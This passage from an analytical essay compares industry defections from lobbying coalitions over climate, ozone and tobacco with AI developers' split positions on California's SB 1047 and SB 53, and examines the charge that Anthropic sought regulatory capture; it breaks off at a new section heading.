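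Business loses on these questions because of the kind of questions they are, and it might lose more often if it were divided on them. Smith's finding therefore doesn't show that unity makes business weaker. Learning what a defection does would require seeing the same rule go through the same legislature with and without the defection, which is impossible.

The finding also applies only loosely to SB 53. Smith studied the whole business community, while SB 53 directly regulates a handful of companies. As long as few voters follow such a bill, those companies can lobby quietly, and their unity may matter a good deal. If AI regulation becomes a major election issue, then by Smith's argument votes will probably matter more than developers' endorsements. A public quarrel between developers could help make it one, because newspapers tend to cover quarrels. A defection could therefore hurt the opposition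 indirectly, even if no other company changed its position.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition is the fullest available test of what happens when companies leave. Brulle reconstructed its history from tax filings, archives, press reports and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. The founders wanted to avoid binding limits on carbon emissions like those the chemical industry had just had to accept on substances that damage the ozone layer.

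The coalition's membership peaked at 79 in June 1991. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up nearly half of its members on average. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15%, but the American Petroleum Institute, which represented all the major oil companies, was a member from the beginning.

The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that mandatory cuts would damage the economy and that developing countries would have to make cuts too. It succeeded for several years. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 contained no binding limits, and in 1993 the Clinton administration settled for a voluntary plan at home.

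The coalition's argument about the science became much harder to make in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month the coalition also received a memo from its own scientists, who rejected nearly all the arguments made by the sceptics it had been promoting. It kept disputing the science anyway, and joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the panel's conclusion. The attack failed, and in July 1996 governments endorsed the report and the Clinton administration backed binding cuts in emissions.

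BP left the coalition in October 1996, according to Brulle. Many other accounts put its exit in 1997, the year its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the risk of climate change was serious enough to act on.

BP's departure does not seem to have badly weakened the coalition. In 1997 its income reached $1.7 million, up from just over $400,000 in 1994, and its spending passed $2 million. Both were the highest in the records, which begin in 1994. Its chief executive, William O'Keefe, later said that it met members of Congress every week. In July the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In September the coalition and several trade associations launched a separate $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty.

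BP's money was easy to replace. Members' dues were the coalition's only income, and $1.7 million divided among the 45 to 70 members it had in those years is $24,000 to $38,000 each. A company of BP's size probably paid more, but the loss was still small compared with the cost of the advertising. BP also stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which remained in the coalition, so BP was still helping to fund an association that fought the treaty.

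The coalition would have tried to raise more money in 1997 whatever BP did, because governments were due to agree on binding cuts at Kyoto that December. The rise in spending therefore doesn't show that BP's exit provoked the remaining members. The 95 to 0 vote doesn't show how strong the coalition was either, since a resolution that no senator opposes has support well beyond one lobby's allies. BP's exit could hardly have changed a result with that margin, so the case is a poor guide to how a firm's exit would affect a close vote.

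The Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but never sent it to the Senate for ratification. In early 1998 the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign. Most members saw no need for one, because the resolution and the Republican majority already stood in the treaty's way. One official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it".

Most of the other large companies left after that, including Shell in 1998, Ford at the end of 1999 and General Motors in early 2000. Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action pushed them to leave. They also gave up less by leaving than BP had because, as another official explained, many American companies thought the United States would never ratify the treaty and had turned to other matters.

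In March 2000 the coalition reorganised so that only trade associations could be members. Individual companies no longer had to defend their membership, and those that had quit could still be represented through their associations. President Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001. That June, the talking points for a meeting between his officials and the coalition gave it part of the credit for the decision. The coalition stopped work that summer and announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

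Other companies followed BP out of the coalition, which eventually collapsed. By then it had gotten what it wanted, and the federal government had imposed no limits on carbon emissions during its existence. Later coalitions took over its methods.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The dispute over the ozone layer ended differently. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed this but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. In 1980 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further regulation.

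The Alliance changed its position in September 1986 and accepted an international limit on production. DuPont publicly endorsed one within days. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still did not want to give the chemicals up, and in early March 1988 its chairman turned down three senators who asked the company to keep its old promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported measurable ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of CFCs altogether.

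DuPont's change of position probably mattered a great deal. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and its statements that substitutes were feasible undercut the industry's main argument, that modern life could not do without the chemicals. BP's view of climate science gave legislators no comparable technical information.

The order of events suggests that DuPont had less influence. The industry's association softened its position before DuPont announced its support, so DuPont did not publicly break with a united lobby. Both changed position when negotiations were under way and American regulators were already under legal pressure to act. DuPont was also well placed to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would create customers for them by removing the cheaper product. Its March 1988 announcement came after the treaty, so it cannot explain why governments adopted the rule, though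 it may have helped them strengthen it.

DuPont did not become a general supporter of environmental regulation either. Brulle notes that a DuPont witness testified to Congress on behalf of the Global Climate Coalition in July 1989, sixteen months after the company's announcement. A company can thus break with its industry over one rule and still help lead the opposition to the next. The climate case also supports Meyer and Staggenborg's condition about success, since companies that had watched the chemical industry lose on ozone organised early to avoid losing on carbon.

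### Tobacco

American cigarette makers had an even more disciplined lobby, and for decades they settled no lawsuits over the harm from smoking. Then, in March 1996, Liggett settled a class action by smokers and lawsuits by five states. It was the smallest of the five large companies, with roughly 2% of the market. In a second round of settlements a year later, Liggett admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over internal documents. The other companies went to court to keep the documents secret.

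In June 1997 the major tobacco companies also reached a deal with the states, offering to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for protection from many lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress. When senators turned it into a tougher bill without the protection the companies wanted, the companies united against it and spent about $40 million on advertising. The bill died in June 1998. That November the companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion, and the settlement gave the FDA no new powers.

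Liggett shows that a small company can do its industry serious damage if it has something the industry's opponents need, in this case the testimony and documents it gave the states. But its larger rivals had other reasons to negotiate. More states were suing them, insiders had already leaked thousands of pages, and the FDA had issued its own rule in August 1996. Liggett also had private motives. It was short of money, and its owner was trying to win control of a larger tobacco company, RJR Nabisco, whose shareholders wanted an end to the lawsuits. Settling a lawsuit is also different from endorsing a law, so Liggett is only a partial example of defection in the sense used for Anthropic.

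Philip Morris fits the definition better. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, then supported a law to give the FDA that authority. Its main competitors opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand stay ahead.

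The law did not pass until June 2009, nine years after Philip Morris's endorsement. The Senate passed a version in 2004 that House negotiators rejected, and in 2008 the House passed a bill that the Bush administration threatened to veto. It became law only after Democrats had won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress. Philip Morris's support may well have made it easier for some legislators to vote yes, but it did not decisively weaken the opposition.

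Philip Morris's endorsement also had drawbacks. The law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright, and it left menthol out of the ban on flavoured ones. Some public health advocates distrusted the bill because Philip Morris wanted it. A firm that breaks with its industry to support a bill can therefore drive away some supporters while attracting others.

### Companies that were never in the coalition

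BP, DuPont, Liggett and Philip Morris all belonged to their industries' opposition before they broke with it. Anthropic had never joined the campaign against state AI laws, so although it defected by endorsing SB 53, it is unclear whether its defection could weaken that campaign.

A member that leaves can take away dues, expertise, knowledge of the coalition's plans and, as Liggett did, secrets. A company that was never a member takes none of these, so its endorsement of a bill leaves the opposition's budget unchanged. But it can still contradict the lobbyists. If they say that no developer could comply with the bill, a developer that says it already does makes that claim harder to defend, whether or not it was ever a member.

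Legislators may give a company's endorsement of regulation less weight when it is predictable. DuPont had disputed the case against CFCs for more than a decade, so people noticed when it changed its position. An endorsement from Anthropic, which has long warned about AI, is less surprising, and a sceptical legislator can treat it as one more safety group's opinion. By that reasoning, a similar endorsement from Meta would weaken the opposition more.

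A company that leaves a coalition may also keep indirect ties to it, as BP did when it left one but stayed in an association that belonged to it. A company can also help fund a campaign while keeping its name off it. Vidomus describes how elite sponsors can publicly distance themselves from a countermovement, and how industries set up front groups that can use rougher tactics than a company would dare to use itself. Judging whether an industry's opposition is softening therefore requires checking where its money goes as well as what its companies say.

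### What to look for

The theory and the earlier cases suggest some things to check in the AI dispute. None of them is conclusive alone, because most have an innocent explanation.

| | If the defection weakens the opposition | If it makes no difference or strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| **Other companies** | Endorse the rule while its passage is still in doubt | Stay silent, or endorse it once it looks likely to pass |
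| **Trade associations** | Drop their opposition, or ask only for amendments | Take a harder line, with fewer dissenters among their members |
| **Money** | Opponents spend less than they did on similar rules | The remaining opponents give more |
| **Legislators** | Undecided ones cite the company as a reason to vote yes | Only the rule's existing supporters cite it |
| **The rule** | Passes where similar rules failed without a defector | Fails, or passes because of an election or a crisis |

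The prediction that remaining members will become more uniform rests on how associations make decisions. An association that wants to keep all its members has to avoid positions that any large member would find intolerable. Once its most moderate member leaves, it can take a harder line even if nobody has changed their mind and the association is smaller and weaker than before.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of an industry's opposition. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a comparison of 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups, found that both sides grow during fights over policy. An AI lobby that spends more after a company defects may only be responding to a larger number of bills, as the Global Climate Coalition probably was in 1997. The comparison also found that the side with steadier income sustains its growth for longer. The gun rights groups depended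 much less than the gun control groups on dramatic events to raise money. An industry with regular contributors can outlast the publicity that a defection brings, so the important question is whether the money is still there a year or two later.

Legislators' remarks are good evidence of a company's influence only when their votes were in doubt. A bill's sponsor will quote any company that supports it. The evidence is far stronger when a senator who opposed an earlier bill supports a new one and names the company as the reason, though the senator may have been swayed by an opinion poll and prefer to credit a respectable company.

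The defection and the rule's success may have the same cause, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. Oil companies came to support methane regulation when they expected it to return, and the CFC producers changed their position while governments were already negotiating. An endorsement is stronger evidence that the firm made a difference if it came when informed people expected the rule to fail, and stronger still if the rule then passed without an election, a disaster or a change in its terms to explain it. Changes to the terms are the most common of these complications, because legislators often weaken a bill to win a company's support. The weaker text may then explain both the company's endorsement and the smaller opposition.

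## How AI companies divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models in just over a year, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the first, SB 1047, under their own names, while Anthropic gave it hesitant support. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the second, SB 53, which required far less of developers.

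### What each bill required

SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care that their models were safe. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The table compares the final text of the vetoed bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), with the enacted law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

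| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one that explains the developer's own approach |
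| **Release** | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No duty |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
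| **Largest civil penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| **New regulator** | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

The critical harms in SB 1047 included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. If the state had sued a developer, the court could have considered how good its safety plan was, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer that took fewer precautions than its rivals would have had a weaker defence. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it, even if a rival's plan is much better.

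The two bills' penalties differ in both size and trigger. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Those penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also have sought damages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, but the Attorney General can seek them even when a company only fails to publish a required document. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million.

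SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Developers that exceed the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the clause sets no penalty for those that don't.

Both bills extended whistleblower protection beyond existing California law, which mainly covers employees who report illegal conduct. Releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not be illegal, so an employee who reports the release could lack protection. In 2024 the large companies said little about this part of SB 1047, even in long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

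### The case against SB 1047

The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Over the summer, developers, investors and business groups wrote to Wiener, other legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom to try to stop it.

OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter of 21 August that frontier models were a federal matter. It said that weapons risks concern national security, and that states would dilute the federal government's expertise by competing for the few people who understand those risks. OpenAI objected mainly to who would regulate, and named no duty that it would be unable to perform. It also listed three bills in Congress that it supported. As it described them, they would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education, none of which would bind a developer. Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence the federal government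 would act, and so far Congress has not.

Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Wiener replied that technology companies had also threatened to leave over the state's 2018 privacy law, then stayed. The Markup reports that Microsoft also opposed the bill and sent lawmakers a lengthy letter.

Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight, raised an objection that was harder to answer. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations" on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's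 computers. But the duty of reasonable care still covered many modified copies, including those with the safeguards removed, and a developer of open-weight models would have had to answer for the foreseeable results of such changes. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to do this, since releasing a dangerous model for free does not make it safer. The legislature could not have satisfied Meta without exempting open models from the bill's central duty.

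Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spoke for startups. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, it said that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers and that the bill's thresholds would soon cover companies like these (a16z, 2024). As evidence, it noted that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But that figure was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning an already covered model. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, more than three times as many.

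a16z's broader point about growth was sounder. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would go from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about ten months. The bill's other condition, computing costs above $100 million, would have excluded models that became cheap to train. a16z thought this condition was nearly meaningless because many AI startups had already raised more than that to pay for training.

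The letter also attacked a clause that made company officers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. In a letter circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator, more than 130 startup founders had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this because perjury requires a lie. The final text dropped the perjury clause but still required a signed statement of compliance. Wiener had accused Andreessen Horowitz of fearmongering, which the firm denied. A year later, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering too.

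Eight groups argued in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories included the trade associations Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and the R Street Institute, a think tank. The groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used the kind of model the bill regulated to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be passed before one happens. They also cited research that found language models could not acquire new skills by themselves, a finding that looks much weaker after models such as Mythos. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) was milder. It accepted that government should regulate AI but called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

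The bill's best-known supporters were researchers. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. Wiener's best argument against relying on the leading developers' existing voluntary safety commitments was that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

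Elon Musk broke with most of the industry in late August 2024 by posting on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, although his own company, xAI, was building large models.

### Anthropic's hesitant support

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that its position on Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was "support if amended", a formal category in California for a group that will back a bill if legislators change it. Among other changes, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety guidance. Wiener had already said he was open to removing it.

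The committee amended the bill in mid-August and removed the proposed division, though the final text gave some of the division's work to an existing agency and the new board. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's suggested version. The company thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain and that parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

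Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 as support, which is accurate only with the qualifier "cautious". The letter was far more favourable than anything from OpenAI, Google or Meta, but a governor could also have quoted it to justify a veto. Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 later, when it endorsed SB 53 and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

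Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is more mixed than simple support for regulation. It bargained over the bill much as a trade association would, and won many of the changes it wanted. Unlike the other large developers, it then said the amended bill was probably worth passing.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

SB 1047 passed the 80-seat Assembly on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

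In his message, which the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 reprints at length, he gave little support to the industry's main arguments. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

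Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, had feared that it would cover too many developers. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He may have had political reasons that he left out of his veto message, but his stated objections left room for another state bill.

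### From the experts' report to the amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment came after the group had finished its work, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the report.

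Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 votes to none. That vote is weak evidence of support for the final law, because Wiener later rewrote the bill to follow the group's report, which came out after the vote.

The final report, published on 17 June, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The experts cited the tobacco industry as a warning because it had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their own models, so the public depends on what they disclose.

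On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee considered a stricter version of the bill than the one that became law. According to the committee's analysis, its amendments would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. They also limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none.

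OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom on 11 August. His letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53. It proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it was already testing its models with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

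The best argument for OpenAI's proposal is that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests require classified information. OpenAI (2025) added in a post the next day that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. But a federal testing agreement might not cover whistleblowers or incident reports, and under the proposal a company that signed one would still have met California's requirements. The proposal would have exempted the largest developers from most of the bill, even after it became law.

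The legislature accepted a small part of the idea. The enacted law lets the state's emergency office recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates the California act. The law has no similar provision for safety plans or whistleblowers, and it does not accept the European code as a substitute. OpenAI's position had nonetheless changed in a year. In 2024 it said that states should leave frontier models to the federal government, and in 2025 it offered to be the first company to sign up to a "California Approach".

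On 12 August the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills. Its main specific objection to SB 53 was the audit requirement, which it called unworkable. It also objected to the "arbitrary nature of measuring compute capability by cost". That complaint fits SB 1047 better, because SB 53 counted operations and revenue instead.

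Both letters went to Governor Newsom while the bill was still before the Assembly. The senders evidently thought the legislature would probably pass something and that he was the person to persuade.

On 2 September, Andreessen Horowitz published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which applies a constitutional doctrine to state AI bills. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Under one test, a court strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, partly because farmers could keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that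 the developer of an open model has no such choice because it cannot keep the model out of a particular state.

Perault and Ramaswamy aimed this argument at New York's RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions. They did not name SB 53, and the argument would apply to it only in part. SB 53 does not require that a developer do business in California, so the complaint about regulating conduct in other states could apply. But they were mainly worried about startups, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Publishing a safety plan also takes little work for a company that already has one, so it would be hard to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

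### The week of the endorsement

The decisive amendments are dated 5 September. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would now send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments of those risks. One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

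Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill on Monday 8 September, after it had been weakened. Anthropic may have been waiting for those changes, or it may have been ready to endorse the stricter version and taken its time. Its statement did not mention the removal of the audits.

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

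### What the trade associations wanted

The associations differed in how firmly they opposed SB 53. California's committees distinguish groups that oppose a bill outright from those that are "opposed unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition in return for changes. On 11 September, five associations opposed SB 53 outright, including Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. Another four, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, were opposed unless amended. The committee's analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. The Consumer Technology Association, for example, was still listed although the audits, its main complaint, had been removed from the bill.

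In a joint letter, TechNet, the California Chamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the recent improvements but argued that the bill should regulate models based on how dangerous they are rather than how much their developers earn. They said a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown. This was their strongest point, because Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 and his working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Legislators had moved further from that advice by raising the revenue threshold to $500 million.

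The act partly addresses this. Every developer above the computing threshold has to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, whatever its revenue, and the legislature wrote into the act that smaller companies might need further rules later. Opponents of state regulation also made incompatible demands, so no threshold could have satisfied all of them. OpenAI wanted California to exempt smaller developers, and Andreessen Horowitz said that compliance costs would cripple them, while the associations complained that the bill exempted small developers. The later dispute about regulatory capture is partly about whether the chosen threshold favours large firms.

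The associations also said that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. The working group had already answered the first complaint by pointing out that dangerous conduct is often legal. The second complaint is stronger, since a safety researcher and an employer may honestly disagree about what is dangerous. But the act requires only that the employee have reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists, so it protects an employee who turns out to be wrong.

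To protect trade secrets, the act lets developers remove sensitive material from what they publish, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The associations wanted more protection than this. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the act does not include that period.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed |
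| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Asked that federal or EU commitments count as compliance |
| **Google, Meta, Microsoft** | Opposed | On neither side of the committee's list |
| **Elon Musk** | Said California should probably pass it | Not on the committee's list |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Opposed | Attacked similar state bills without naming SB 53 |
| **Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group** | Opposed | Opposed outright |
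| **Consumer Technology Association** | Supported the veto | Opposed outright and asked for a veto |
| **TechNet, California Chamber, Computer & Communications Industry Association** | Objected that it overlooked small developers | Opposed unless amended |

Anthropic's endorsement mentions one industry body it belongs to, the Frontier Model Forum, where developers share safety research. The forum is not among the supporters or opponents on the committee's list. Anthropic did not say in its endorsement whether it paid dues to any of the nine associations that opposed the bill. If it did, it helped fund opposition to a bill it publicly supported, as BP did after leaving the Global Climate Coalition.

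### Did the endorsement help SB 53 pass?

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably made little difference in the legislature. The bill had already gone through its Assembly committees without a single vote against it. The legislature had also passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill, despite open opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, so legislators who had voted for that bill were unlikely to need Anthropic's support to vote for a weaker one.

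It did not visibly split the opposition either. The committee's July and September analyses listed the same main associations in the same categories. The Senate had passed the bill without opposition in May, but eight senators voted against it in September. Party politics and the new duties on developers could both explain that change.

There is no good public evidence that Anthropic's endorsement moved Newsom to sign SB 53. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic had written to him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's support was firmer by September 2025, but SB 53 also followed the advice of experts Newsom had chosen, and it left out SB 1047's audits, liability and ban on unsafe releases. Any of these changes could explain his signature without Anthropic. Newsom also gave a reason of his own in his signing statement, which presented the law as a blueprint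 for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Anthropic's letter was still useful to the bill's supporters. More than fifty organisations backed SB 53, including labour unions, parents' groups and AI safety groups, and the committee used Anthropic's letter to present the case in favour in its analysis. It also singled Anthropic out as a frontier developer in the opening summary. As the only supporter that would have to follow the rules, Anthropic could best answer the claim that they were unworkable. But that claim had been strongest against the audits, which legislators had removed three days before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

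## The charge that Anthropic sought regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. If he was right, legislators should treat the company's endorsement as a bid for market share and its rivals' opposition as self-defence. The charge should be tested separately against SB 53 and against the much stronger rules Anthropic has since asked for.

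### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "true creatures", powerful and hard to predict. He was "deeply afraid", partly because developers do not fully understand the systems they build and partly because those systems had begun writing some of their successors' code.

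The essay contains little about policy, and Clark named no bill in it. He urged the public to force AI companies to disclose what they know about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also expected a crisis of some kind, observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted policy ideas ready for it. That passage suits his critics, because a suspicious reader could take it as a plan to turn fear into regulation. It is also ordinary advice, since legislators do pass laws after disasters and often pass bad ones when nobody has prepared.

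Sacks answered on X on 14 October. Besides alleging regulatory capture, he wrote that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the post intensified a frustration that had been building for months.

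Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared disclosure by AI developers to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought openness now could prevent the kind of reactive, restrictive regulation that the nuclear industry faced.

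A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53's safety-plan duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The customer argument is a good one for startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't apply to startups that train their own models to compete with Claude, which are the ones a company seeking regulatory capture would want to hinder.

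Reid Hoffman's defence of Anthropic barely addressed the argument. He called the company "one of the good guys" and listed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI beside it as companies trying to deploy AI safely, Nolan reported. Sacks didn't address the argument either, replying that Hoffman was a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made a more specific charge, accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country.

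Critics had been accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture since 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to license powerful models. That June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that some AI executives wanted regulation to shield their companies from startups and open-source competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested much the same at a Paris summit in February 2025. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

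### Was Anthropic responsible for the state laws?

Sacks's second claim is easier to check. Most state AI laws do not concern frontier models. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support, and it endorsed SB 53 after the bill had cleared its committees. The California Legislature's (2025) official analysis of SB 53 lists no developer among the bill's sources.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. So Anthropic did contribute to these laws, and its contribution has grown since Sacks wrote. But Sacks was wrong to call it "principally responsible" in October 2025, because California would probably have had the same law without Anthropic.

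### The argument of August 2026

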